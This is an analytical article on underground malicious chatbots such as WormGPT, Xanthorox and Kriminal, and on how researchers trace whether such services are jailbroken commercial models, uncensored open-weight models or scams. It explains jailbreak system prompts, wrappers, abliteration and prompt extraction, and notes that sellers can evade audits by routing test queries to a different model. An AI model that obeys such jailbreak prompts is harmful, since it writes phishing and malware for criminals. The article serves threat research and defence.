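# Underground malicious chatbots: criminal models, jailbroken commercial models or scams?

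## What is an underground malicious chatbot, and what could be behind one?

An underground malicious chatbot is a service or program that works much like ChatGPT, but its seller markets it for crime or promises buyers, some of them criminals, that it will refuse nothing. Sellers began offering such chatbots in 2023 on hacking forums and the messaging app Telegram, and some now run ordinary websites with price lists. WormGPT is the best known; others include FraudGPT, Xanthorox and Kriminal. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of the trade, covered nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 such services on offer by October 2023. Sellers advertised all 14 as able to produce malicious code and ten as able to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.

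Many sellers claim to have built their own criminal AI. Buyers can do little to check this, because the chat window looks the same whatever produces the answers. The chatbot could run on a model that criminals trained or on a well-known commercial model prompted to break its rules, or there could be no working product.

### How a chatbot service is put together

Every chatbot service, honest or criminal, has the same few parts. The user types into an interface, such as a web page, an app or a Telegram bot. A backend model generates the answers. This is a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The operator places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every user message. An airline might use it to keep the model on the subject of flights, while a criminal seller might use it to tell the model that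 its name is WormGPT and that it has no rules. The user normally never sees these instructions, and a model will usually use whatever name the operator gives it, so the name on the screen is poor evidence of which model is running.

The interface and the system prompt cost little to make. But Ciancaglini and Sancho, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, point out in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that training a competitive model from scratch takes huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise. They think it makes far more economic sense for a criminal to exploit a model that somebody else has paid for.

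The companies behind the leading models have added guardrails to prevent criminal use. The main one is refusal training. After the model has learned to write, its developer trains it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, until it declines harmful requests. In an example from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, ChatGPT responds to a request for a phishing email with an apology. Providers also run filters that check requests and answers, and they can ban customers who break their account rules. Refusal training changes what a model tends to do, but mostly not what it is able to do. The methods described below can work because a model that declines to write a phishing email is still able to write one.

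Sellers promise anonymity as well as a chatbot that won't refuse requests, because criminals worry about being traced. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, a 2024 survey of the criminal market by Trend Micro's research arm, notes that this fear also makes them wary of using ChatGPT directly.

A seller can get a backend model in two basic ways. Most commercial models are available only through the provider's API, an interface through which software sends requests to a model on the provider's own computers, usually with an account key and a charge per use. The provider therefore handles every request. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and alter it. Cisco Talos used free software to run a version of Meta's Llama 2 this way and had it write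 a phishing email. The drawback is that larger models, which generally give better answers, need more powerful machines. Some companies also host open-weight models and sell access to them through an API, so a seller who uses an open-weight model does not necessarily run it on their own machine.

What lies behind a malicious chatbot matters because it affects whether the model's provider can block its use. A provider can cut off an API customer, as Google did when it disabled the accounts associated with Xanthorox, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

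### Getting answers that a model should refuse

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer requests its guardrails should block. A common kind asks the model to play a character who doesn't have to follow the rules. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, people began jailbreaking ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it in late 2022, many of them for fun.

A jailbreak can also go into the system prompt, so the customer doesn't have to supply it. The result is a wrapper, a service that adds its own interface and system prompt to somebody else's model. BlackhatGPT is one such wrapper, although its seller presented it as a new criminal model. TrendAI connected to an address visible in one of the seller's demonstration videos and found a user interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API. Building something similar takes little skill. Lin and colleagues found 198 free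 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can choose a model, write a system prompt and publish the combination.

A reseller forwards requests to a provider's API and sells the answers at a markup. It can also be a wrapper. Kriminal is a website that charges ten cents for each message answered by xAI's model Grok. It is both a reseller and a wrapper, according to *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, an analysis of the site's code by the security company ThreatDown.

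Other methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The makers of Pygmalion-13B, for instance, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-13B on data that included sexual and other "not safe for work" material, so that it would play roles the original would not. Abliteration edits the model's weights directly, without further training. In many models, the tendency to refuse corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the model's internal calculations, and someone with the weights can edit them to suppress that pattern. A hobbyist might do this to a Llama model and publish the edited copy.

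An uncensored model does not refuse harmful requests, either because nobody trained it to or because somebody removed the training. Llama 2 Uncensored, the model in the Cisco test, is one example. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which traced how open models descend from one another, identified over 11,000 uncensored models, one with more than 19 million installs. Those installs include people who wanted the model for any purpose, so they don't measure criminal use. But because such models are already available, a seller would have to build little.

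"Uncensored" and "open-weight" are separate properties. An uncensored model answers almost any request, while an open-weight model has weights that can be downloaded. Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two older OpenAI models, hardly refused at all, and Lin and colleagues class them as uncensored. Yet customers could reach them only through OpenAI's API, and the researchers found no downloadable copies in the usual repositories. The seller of Evil-GPT connected buyers to Davinci-003 without a jailbreak, because none was needed. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.3, but its standard chat version has been trained to refuse some requests.

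| | Trained to refuse | Hardly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Available only through an API | GPT-3.5, Claude | Davinci-002, Davinci-003 (both since retired) |
| Weights available to download | Llama 3.3 | Llama 2 Uncensored, Pygmalion-13B |

### From WormGPT to the open web

CodeGPT was on sale before WormGPT. Its listing, the earliest that Lin and colleagues found, appeared on 12 April 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking site. CodeGPT relied on jailbreaks, cost ten of the forum's own tokens and drew little attention outside the forum.

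WormGPT was the one that became famous. Its seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who posted as "Last", reportedly started work in February 2023 and announced the project on Hack Forums in March. He put it on sale in June, and *WormGPT* (2026), a history of the name by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, gives the date as 28 June. Accounts that date the launch to March seem to be counting from the announcement. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) puts the price at €60 to €100 a month, or around €5,000 for a private installation. The programmer told the reporter Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2023) that the service ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, and that roughly 200 customers had paid. He also claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware data, which he did not disclose.

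In July the security firm SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. SlashNext called the results "unsettling" in a write-up that also appeared as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), and news outlets worldwide picked up the story. Imitators quickly followed, and the number of listings that Lin and colleagues tracked rose from two to 12 over July and August. FraudGPT, XXXGPT and WolfGPT appeared in July, and DarkBERT, DarkBARD, BadGPT, EscapeGPT and several more in August. Prices ranged from a one-time payment of $10 to $199 a month.

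By then the seller of the original, WormGPT, was trying to make it respectable. He told Krebs on Security that he had blocked requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects, and a message on WormGPT's Telegram channel said the service was "uncensored, not blackhat" ("blackhat" is slang for criminal hacking). But in late July he was still telling forum buyers that its malware would get past most antivirus programs. Krebs published his identity on 8 August 2023, and WormGPT's makers closed it the same day, blaming the publicity. On 9 August somebody was already advertising Evil-GPT as the best alternative, for ten dollars.

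Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original service closed. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* recorded that WormGPT and DarkBERT were both back on the market by mid-2024. That October, a user of BreachForums, another hacking site, advertised a WormGPT that customers reached through Telegram, and in February 2025 a different user advertised another. Simonovich, a researcher at the network-security company Cato Networks, gained access to both and concluded that the earlier one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the later one on Grok. In September 2025 another seller began promoting "WormGPT 4", with its own website, at $50 a month or $220 for life. Its developers will neither confirm nor deny what model they use, according to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

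Ciancaglini and Sancho consider the chance that any of these newer services descends from the original "vanishingly small". Findings about "WormGPT" in 2023 and in 2025 therefore concern different products by different people, and we can learn almost nothing about one by testing the other.

Over the same period, the trade moved into the open. According to Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, the seller of Xanthorox announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and was advertising it on forums by February 2025. The seller later charged $300 a month for what they described as an uncensored model on private hardware. KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 dates to July 2025, is free on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. Two public websites also used the WormGPT name, and in February 2026 somebody posted what they said was the customer database of one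 of them, with the email addresses and payment data of more than 19,000 users. Kriminal, which ThreatDown examined in 2026, appears in Google searches. It takes cryptocurrency through a checkout like any online shop's, and subscriptions range from free to $99 a month.

### The candidate answers

When a seller advertises an AI without limits, then, what might the buyer actually be talking to?

An underground malicious chatbot might run on a model that somebody has trained or altered for malicious use, as many advertisements suggest. A criminal group could train a new model from scratch. It would take far less work to fine-tune or abliterate an open-weight model, and less still to download a model that hobbyists have already uncensored and rename it. FreedomGPT, one of the services in the 2023 sample, offered an off-the-shelf model called Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. Nobody in the criminal market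 needed to train anything for that, so evidence that a service runs on an uncensored model doesn't show that criminals made the model.

The chatbot might instead be a commercial model running on its provider's computers. The seller may add a jailbreak to the system prompt, though sellers could use the earlier Davinci models without one. The seller may pay for the account or use a stolen key. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market overview by the security company Rapid7, describes a trade in stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys alongside the chatbots.

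The chatbot might also be vaporware, meaning the seller takes payment and delivers nothing, or something very unlike what they advertised. When Cisco Talos tried to access FraudGPT, the seller supplied a login that did not work and then asked for more money.

These possibilities overlap. ThreatDown found that Kriminal relies mainly on Grok, with Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 handling specialised tasks. Kriminal also offers Anthropic's Claude for long documents, though the site's code does not show how it gets access. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the link to Claude as less firmly established than the one to Grok. Simonovich infers from the behaviour of the Mixtral-based WormGPT that it probably combines a system prompt with fine-tuning.

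Services also change, sometimes against the seller's wishes. When OpenAI retired the two Davinci models on 4 January 2024, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT all stopped working. A seller who loses a model this way can close down or switch to another model and keep the name. Rapid7 describes FraudGPT as having moved from a standalone model to a wrapper around commercial ones. That is hard to reconcile with Cisco's failure to get any product, unless different sellers have been using the name or the early model never existed. A finding about what runs behind one of these services therefore applies only to one seller's product at the time it was examined.

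## How can an outsider tell which model is answering?

A malicious chatbot's backend model usually runs on a computer that buyers can't inspect, so investigators have to identify it indirectly. The weakest evidence is generally the seller's claims and the chatbot's own statements. Stronger evidence includes, in roughly increasing order of strength, a recovered system prompt, the service's network traffic and web code, its source code, and a statistical comparison with known models. The strongest is generally confirmation by the provider whose model the service used. This ranking depends mainly on how easily a seller could fake the evidence and how easily it could mislead by accident. There are exceptions, since a complete program that the buyer can read and run is often more conclusive than a statistical match.

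### The sample in the Malla study

Lin and colleagues used most of these methods in *Malla*, named after their term for a malicious application built on a language model. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They searched for 145 keywords related to language models, had GPT-4 make a first selection and checked the results by hand. That left 25 listings for 14 services. They paid for seven of these services and obtained free copies of two others.

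The researchers also searched Poe and FlowGPT, the two public chatbot-building websites, and found 749 applications. An automatic text filter flagged 571 of them as suspicious. The researchers then asked each flagged application for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, making each request three times, and kept the application if at least one answer was usable. This left 198 applications, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

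Free projects therefore make up 93% of the paper's 212 malicious applications. People who build on these two websites generally choose from the models offered there, so the projects were very unlikely to reveal a model that a criminal had trained. The nine services are the useful part of the sample for finding out whether such models exist.

### What the seller and the chatbot claim

Sellers have good reasons to claim they have their own model, because it sounds more valuable than a jailbreak and because admitting to using OpenAI's API could lead OpenAI to close their account. The seller of Xanthorox said it used no other company's models, and Kriminal was advertised with a similar claim, but investigators found that both relied on commercial models. An admission that a service uses a commercial model is therefore more credible than a denial. DarkGPT's chat page, for example, stated that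 the service ran on OpenAI's Davinci-003.

Asking a chatbot which model it runs on is unreliable. A language model doesn't look up its own name. It generates a likely answer, which will be right only if the developer trained the model on its identity or the operator put the correct name in the system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models reached through the API without system instructions could not identify themselves. Wrappers normally reach their models through an API too.

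Models also pick up other models' names from their training text. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven misstated their identity. They also collected earlier examples in which Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 when reached through the API. The researchers checked whether the models that misstated their identity were copies of the models they named. The outputs were too different, so the researchers concluded that the models had made the answers up.

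A seller can also deliberately make a chatbot misidentify itself. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models from other developers a system prompt saying they were Meta's Llama. All three then identified themselves correctly much less often, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt and named their real developer. Even without a false prompt, direct questions about a model's size or numerical precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. Sancho and colleagues relied on a similar self-report when they inferred that Xanthorox ran on Gemini Pro 1.0 specifically, based on the amount of text the chatbot said it could handle at once. That inference is therefore much weaker than their conclusion that the service used some version of Gemini.

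An example with invented numbers gives a sense of what a chatbot's statement is worth. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a service runs on a particular model, M. If it does, the chatbot will name M 80% of the time. If it runs on something else, the chatbot will still name M 20% of the time. The investigator asks, and the chatbot names M. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

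P(M, given that the chatbot named M) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The answer raises the probability from 30% to about 63%, which is helpful but far from proof. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20% chance of a false answer of M. If the seller has instructed the chatbot to name M whatever it runs on, the answer is equally likely either way and the probability stays at 30%. If the seller has told the chatbot to use a criminal brand name and it names M anyway, a false answer might be rarer. With a 5% chance instead of 20%, the probability would rise to about 87%. This happened with Kriminal, which named Grok when asked to drop its persona. ThreatDown still treated the answer as "suggestive, not evidence", because an operator can make a service report anything.

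Asking the same question many times is of limited help in identifying a model, because its answers can be consistent but wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves were very stable from one test to the next but fitted other models about as well as the model giving them.

### Prompts, traffic and code

Investigators can often get a chatbot to repeat its hidden system prompt. Lin and colleagues tried this on the 55 projects that concealed their prompts and recovered text from 54. To check the method, they also ran it on 143 projects whose prompts were public. It worked 93% of the time, and the recovered text scored 0.83 for similarity of meaning (1 is a perfect match). A recovered prompt is therefore usually close to the original, though its wording may differ. A chatbot can also invent a prompt, so Sancho and colleagues extracted Xanthorox's prompt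 several times before trusting it.

Even an accurate copy of a chatbot's prompt is only indirect evidence of which model is answering. If the prompt contains a jailbreak, the underlying model probably refuses some requests, since a seller with an uncensored model wouldn't need one. That counts against a purpose-built criminal AI, but it doesn't show whether the model is a commercial one such as GPT-3.5 or the standard chat version of Llama 3.3, because both have refusal training.

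Network traffic can provide more specific evidence, and anyone using a chatbot on a website can record what their browser sends and receives. In EscapeGPT's traffic, Lin and colleagues found one field that named GPT-3.5 and another that named a jailbreak. The browser also downloads the page's code, where sellers sometimes leave revealing details. Kriminal's code listed its AI suppliers next to links to the pages where the operators top up their credit. A seller could plant such details, but has little reason to invent billing links that contradict the advertising.

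The browser normally contacts only the seller's server, which then contacts the backend model where an outsider can't see it. The seller wrote the model label that the outsider sees, and that label may be out of date or the server may ignore it.

Source code is strong evidence of which model is answering when the whole program runs on the buyer's machine. The sellers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT supplied their programs as code, so Lin and colleagues could read which OpenAI model each one called. A false model name in the code would have broken the product. Both services also stopped working when OpenAI retired those models, which is consistent with the code. But few sellers hand over a complete program, and if the program calls the seller's own server, the buyer's code doesn't show which model that server uses.

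The nine services in the sample show how uneven the evidence can be within a single study:

| Service | Main evidence | Backend model |
|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | Source code | Davinci-003 |
| WolfGPT | Source code | Davinci-002 |
| XXXGPT | Its page on Poe | GPT-3.5 |
| BadGPT | Network traffic | GPT-3.5 |
| EscapeGPT | Network traffic and output classifier | GPT-3.5 |
| DarkGPT | Its own claim and output classifier | Davinci-003 |
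| FreedomGPT | Download link in its code repository and output classifier | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored |
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | Jailbreak prompts | None listed |

One of the paper's tables lists EscapeGPT as using an uncensored model. That conflicts with both the traffic and the classifier, so GPT-3.5 is better supported.

### Comparing answers with those of known models

Lin and colleagues had clues about which models DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT used, but could not see what ran on the sellers' servers, so they compared the services' answers with those of known models. Models differ in wording, layout and coding style, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) can learn these differences.

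The researchers started with six candidates: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two Davinci models, plus GPT-J, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. They chose these as the models that malicious services and projects exploited most. They then sent each candidate 20 requests for malicious code at 21 temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. They ran each combination six times, for a total of 15,120 queries. Six failed, leaving 15,114 responses from known models.

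The researchers next turned each response into a vector, a list of numbers that a classifier can process. Many responses mixed explanation with code, so they converted the two separately. For the text, they used SBERT, which gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, and for the code, they used a comparable tool called Code2Vec. They then joined the two vectors and trained a neural network to predict which of the six models had produced the response.

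To test the classifier, they split the responses into five parts, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. Precision and recall were both 0.87, which means that when the classifier attributed a response to a model, it was right about 87% of the time, and that it correctly identified about 87% of each model's responses. Random guessing among six models would be right about 17% of the time. The researchers then ran the classifier on the three services and got the attributions in the table.

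These results agreed with what the researchers already suspected from DarkGPT's claim, EscapeGPT's traffic and FreedomGPT's download link. This agreement is more persuasive than the 0.87 score, because the score comes from responses to the same 20 requests that the researchers used in training. They also don't mention including any seller's system prompt in the training, and such a prompt could change how a model writes.

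The classifier also had no "none of these" option. If FreedomGPT had run on a seventh model, perhaps one that a criminal had trained, the classifier would still have assigned it to one of the six. Researchers call this a closed-set method. It can help choose among known models, but it could not have detected a new criminal model, so its three attributions are no evidence that such models don't exist.

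Newer systems can reject all the candidates. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which studies the models behind coding assistants, describes a system that finds the closest known model, then uses a separate detector to decide whether the match is good enough to accept. The researchers train that detector on some models missing from the reference list and test it on others. Unknown models are still hard to reject, though. In one test, *DistDNA* (2026), another identification method, wrongly accepted about 18% of samples from unknown models as known ones, even at a setting strict enough to reject about 15% of samples from known models.

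### What newer fingerprinting can and can't establish

Identifying a model from its behaviour is now a research field called model fingerprinting. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), an early system, sends an application carefully chosen questions. It could distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, including when the system prompt was unknown.

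More recent work identifies models by their arbitrary preferences. Questions with no correct answer distinguish models better than difficult questions, to which good models tend to give the same correct answer. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked models to choose one African animal from a list. GPT-5.6-Luna picked the giraffe 20 times out of 20, while Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant 18 times. With ten such questions, they identified the right model among 25 candidates 99% of the time. They designed the test to help website operators identify the model behind a visiting AI agent, but an investigator could put similar questions to a chatbot. A criminal persona might change these preferences more than the ordinary tasks they tested did.

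Long system prompts are known to make a model harder to identify. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) argue in *AdaptPrint* that a fixed list of questions works badly because a service's instructions can affect the answer more than the question does, and because filters may block unusual questions. Their method asks the service ordinary questions about its own subject. It then puts the same questions to the candidate models, has them continue the service's answers and asks follow-up questions. It picks the candidate whose responses are most consistent with the service's. Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidates, the method ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than the method they compared it with. This result is a more realistic guide than the 99% figure to how often an outsider could identify the model behind a disguised chatbot.

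The closest parallel to the criminal market is "shadow APIs", which unofficially resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the provider doesn't sell it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap to check eight advertised models at each of three resellers. Eleven of the 24 connections failed the check. LLMmap was right 96% of the time on six connections that the researchers set up with known backends. They caution that a match "supports but does not prove" the identity of the backend, so a service that passes may still not be genuine.

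One of their results shows why. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. Yet it scored only about two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, a far smaller drop than one would expect from such a swap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score close to the claimed model on standard tests. But it seems at least as likely that the resellers were using a stronger model missing from the reference list, and that GLM-4-9B was only the nearest match.

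Fingerprints are also poor at revealing changes to a model. In the same audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, against 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. They also say that outside tests cannot establish whether somebody has fine-tuned a substituted model. A fingerprint might therefore show that a malicious chatbot runs on some kind of Llama, but not whether the seller altered the model for crime or left it unchanged.

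Much of the research on checking APIs addresses the easier problem of whether a seller is providing the model it named, which an auditor can check by comparing the service with a genuine copy. Cai and colleagues report that text classifiers in earlier work could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but in their own tests the classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed version of itself. A "custom criminal AI" is sold as a model that nobody else has, so there is no genuine copy to compare, and investigators can only test the service against models they suspect it uses.

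A seller can interfere with that as well. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can recognise unusual test questions and send them to a different model from the one that answers ordinary customers. A seller can also hide a substitution by mixing models. When a compressed model supplied only a fifth of the answers, a statistical test that Cai and colleagues tried could no longer detect it better than chance. They conclude that no software method works reliably against a provider set on evading it. Special hardware that certifies which model is running would be more dependable, but the operator has to install it, which a criminal seller is unlikely to do.

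### Confirmation by the provider

If an investigator gives a commercial provider the wording and time of some test questions, the provider may be able to find them in its logs and trace the account that sent them. The seller cannot control that evidence. The best example is Google's statement that Xanthorox had been using its models, which is much stronger evidence than the chatbot's claim to be Gemini. But Google did not name the version or say whether Xanthorox also used other companies' models.

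A provider's silence is weak evidence that its model isn't being used, because the provider may not have looked or may prefer not to publicise the abuse. When a seller runs a downloaded open-weight model on a private machine, no provider has records to check. The best evidence is therefore available mainly for services that use commercial models. A count of confirmed cases will tend to overstate how common those services are, because investigators may have nothing better than a fingerprint to identify a private model.

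### GhostGPT, an undecided case

Sometimes investigators can't tell which kind of model a chatbot uses. The email-security company Abnormal Security says in *How GhostGPT Empowers Cybercriminals with Uncensored AI* (2025) that GhostGPT, a chatbot sold through Telegram, probably uses either a jailbroken version of ChatGPT or an open-source model.

Abnormal Security describes one test, in which GhostGPT wrote a convincing phishing email imitating the document-signing service Docusign. The test shows that the product worked, but either a criminal model or a jailbroken commercial one could have written the email. The underlying model is also harder to identify because customers reach the seller's bot through Telegram. An investigator has no website code to read, and a customer's network traffic would show only a connection to Telegram. A recovered system prompt or a fingerprint might have narrowed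 the choice, and OpenAI could have checked its logs, but the company reports none of these.

Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* is less cautious and lists GhostGPT among the models that criminals "developed" themselves. Abnormal Security tested GhostGPT but couldn't identify the model behind it, so its findings don't support Talos' description if "developed" means more than adding a name and an interface. A reader who saw only Talos' list could easily count GhostGPT as a criminal-built model.

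### Who does the testing

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the threat they describe. Abnormal Security's article ends by calling AI-powered security the "only effective way" to block such emails and inviting readers to book a demonstration. Trend Micro's article on Xanthorox recommends the company's own filtering product, and ThreatDown's article on Kriminal carries an advertisement warning readers they have six months to prepare.

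This gives the companies a reason to make the chatbots sound dangerous and to publish their most alarming findings. It is a weaker reason to distrust the technical details, particularly when others can check them. ThreatDown printed the part of Kriminal's web code that names the suppliers, and Google confirmed Trend Micro's main finding about Xanthorox. Trend Micro also called Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming", although a more alarming verdict would have helped it sell more filters. Claims about a chatbot's power or popularity deserve more suspicion when the company offers only one successful test or a count of forum views, as Abnormal Security did.

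Academic researchers have less to sell than the companies do, but they too can test only the services they can obtain. Lin and colleagues failed to obtain five of their 14 services, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two most famous. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do and refused to deal with them. Their working sample therefore leans towards sellers who will supply almost anyone. A model that a gang trained for its own use, or shared only with people it trusted, would probably never have appeared among the 13,353 listings.

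## Which services are jailbroken commercial models?

Most of the malicious chatbots that investigators have traced to a specific model use a commercial one. Google has confirmed that Xanthorox used its models, Kriminal's web code lists xAI as its main AI supplier, and six of the seven services whose models Lin and colleagues identified in 2023 used OpenAI's. "Jailbroken commercial model" is a slightly loose name for these services, because some sellers didn't need a jailbreak and others also use open-weight models that another company hosts. But in all these cases, the buyer pays an underground seller for answers generated on a legitimate company's computers.

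### One request through a wrapper

Suppose a buyer asks for a phishing email on a malicious chatbot's web page. The message first goes to the seller's server, where software puts the seller's system prompt, including a jailbreak and a criminal persona, in front of it. The software also adds the earlier messages from the chat, because a language model doesn't retain them between requests. As Simonovich explained in The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, each customer message joins a conversation that already contains the seller's instructions, so the jailbreak can affect every answer.

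The seller's software then sends the bundle to the provider's API with an account key. The provider's model writes the email, the provider charges the key's account, and the seller's server returns the email to the buyer under the seller's brand. The buyer never deals with the provider, because the request reaches the provider under the seller's account. But the provider still receives the full text of the request, whatever the seller has promised about privacy.

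Providers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. An example with invented prices shows how much a seller might keep. Say the provider charges $3 for every million tokens the model reads and $15 for every million it writes. The system prompt is 500 tokens long, each customer message is 100 and each answer is 600. The first message in a chat then costs the seller about one cent:

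(600 × $3 + 600 × $15) / 1,000,000 = $0.0108

By the twentieth message, the software is also resending 19 earlier exchanges of 700 tokens each, so the model reads 13,900 tokens and the cost rises to about five cents:

(13,900 × $3 + 600 × $15) / 1,000,000 = $0.0507

Kriminal charges ten cents for a single message, which would leave the seller about nine cents on the first message and five on the twentieth. Its subscriptions cost less per message, between 5 and 6.5 cents, and range from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. At those prices a long chat could use up nearly the whole markup, which may be one reason the plans limit the number of messages. The seller would recover some of that money from customers who don't use their full allowance, and a seller with a stolen key pays nothing.

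### Xanthorox

The seller of Xanthorox made unusually specific claims about having built their own AI. According to Sancho and colleagues, the seller said that older tools such as WormGPT and Evil-GPT had relied on jailbreaks of existing models, but that Xanthorox used custom-built models on dedicated servers and did not need APIs from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The main selling point was privacy, since this setup would keep customers' requests away from the big AI companies. The web version cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency, and a $2,500-a-year package added custom fine-tuning and round-the-clock support.

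The seller had already cast doubt on this story. Scientific American reported in 2025 that the seller had admitted on their Telegram channel to struggling with hardware limits while using versions of Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't run it on a private server. If the admission was true, at least some requests went to servers the seller didn't control.

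Sancho and colleagues tested the service to find out what it was running on. They got the system prompt by asking for it. The prompt contained instructions to disregard every rule and moral limit and to adopt the personality of a flirtatious woman, though the researchers could see no criminal use for the flirting. It also described two tools, one for roleplay and one for looking up information.

They next asked the chatbot to summarise the seller's fine-tuning data. Its answers, which stayed much the same over several attempts, described material meant to produce a character without inhibitions. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuning only removed guardrails and set the personality. This is their weakest finding, because the answers closely matched the system prompt. The chatbot may just have been repeating its instructions, and the seller may not have fine-tuned anything. The tests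 do, however, give some reason to think that nobody had trained the model on up-to-date criminal material, because it lacked information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities.

The researchers also looked for a vector store, a collection of documents that a chatbot can search before it answers. A criminal service might fill one with forum posts or stolen data, but they found no sign of one in Xanthorox. The interface had a switch for internet access, but turning it on always produced an error message. Xanthorox's abilities therefore depended almost entirely on the underlying model.

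When asked repeatedly what that model was, the chatbot answered that it was a Gemini Pro model from Google. It also said that its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, was 72,000 tokens. Sancho and colleagues guessed from this figure that the version was Gemini Pro 1.0. The name "Gemini" was more informative than the figure, because Gemini models run on Google's own infrastructure, while Google releases its downloadable models under the name Gemma. If the chatbot was right, the claim of private servers could apply at most to the website in front of the model.

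The jailbreak in the system prompt was a more basic problem for the seller's story, because a seller with their own model would not have needed one. They could have removed the model's guardrails or started from one of the many free uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The jailbreak and the answers about Gemini gave the researchers good reason to contact Google.

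Google confirmed the link. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes Xanthorox as running on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini. Sancho and colleagues had already thought the service might switch between backends as it suited the seller. Google doesn't name the other commercial products, but Claude and DeepSeek would fit the seller's earlier admission.

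Other people also wrote most of the software around the models. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists four free, open-source programs. LibreChat-AI and Open WebUI provide ready-made chat pages, Crush is a coding assistant, and Hexstrike AI connects a model to security-testing tools. The seller linked these programs to the commercial models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for letting models use outside software.

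Xanthorox's coding tool, Agentex, may explain how a seller could call such a service "local" and be partly right. Agentex turns a description of a malicious program into one that is ready to run. Sancho and colleagues could not test it, but the seller's demonstration video suggests that it runs on the customer's computer and contacts Xanthorox's model through an API. If so, the tool is local, but the model that writes the code runs on a remote server.

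### Kriminal

The operators of Kriminal denied using this method almost word for word. On a cybercrime network, they advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". In August 2026, ThreatDown compared that claim with the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser, and separately with what the chatbot said about itself. The two kinds of evidence mostly agree, but they don't cover the same things:

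| | What the site's code lists | What the chatbot said |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Grok 3, in several versions, from xAI | Grok 4, from xAI |
| Specialised tasks | Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, through OpenRouter | No answer reported |
| Long documents | Claude, with no source of access given | No answer reported |
| Live web search | Tavily | Tavily |

According to the code, xAI's models are the main engine for all chats and for the site's AI agents, which carry out longer, multi-step tasks. OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many models through a single API, supplies the agents' specialist models. The billing links beside the entries for xAI, OpenRouter and the search company Tavily are good evidence of which companies the operators pay, but not of which model answered a particular message.

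Besides naming Grok, the chatbot output its system prompt, a single block of text placed before every request that tells the model to ignore its rules. If that text is close to the original, Kriminal is a jailbroken commercial model, despite its operators' denial.

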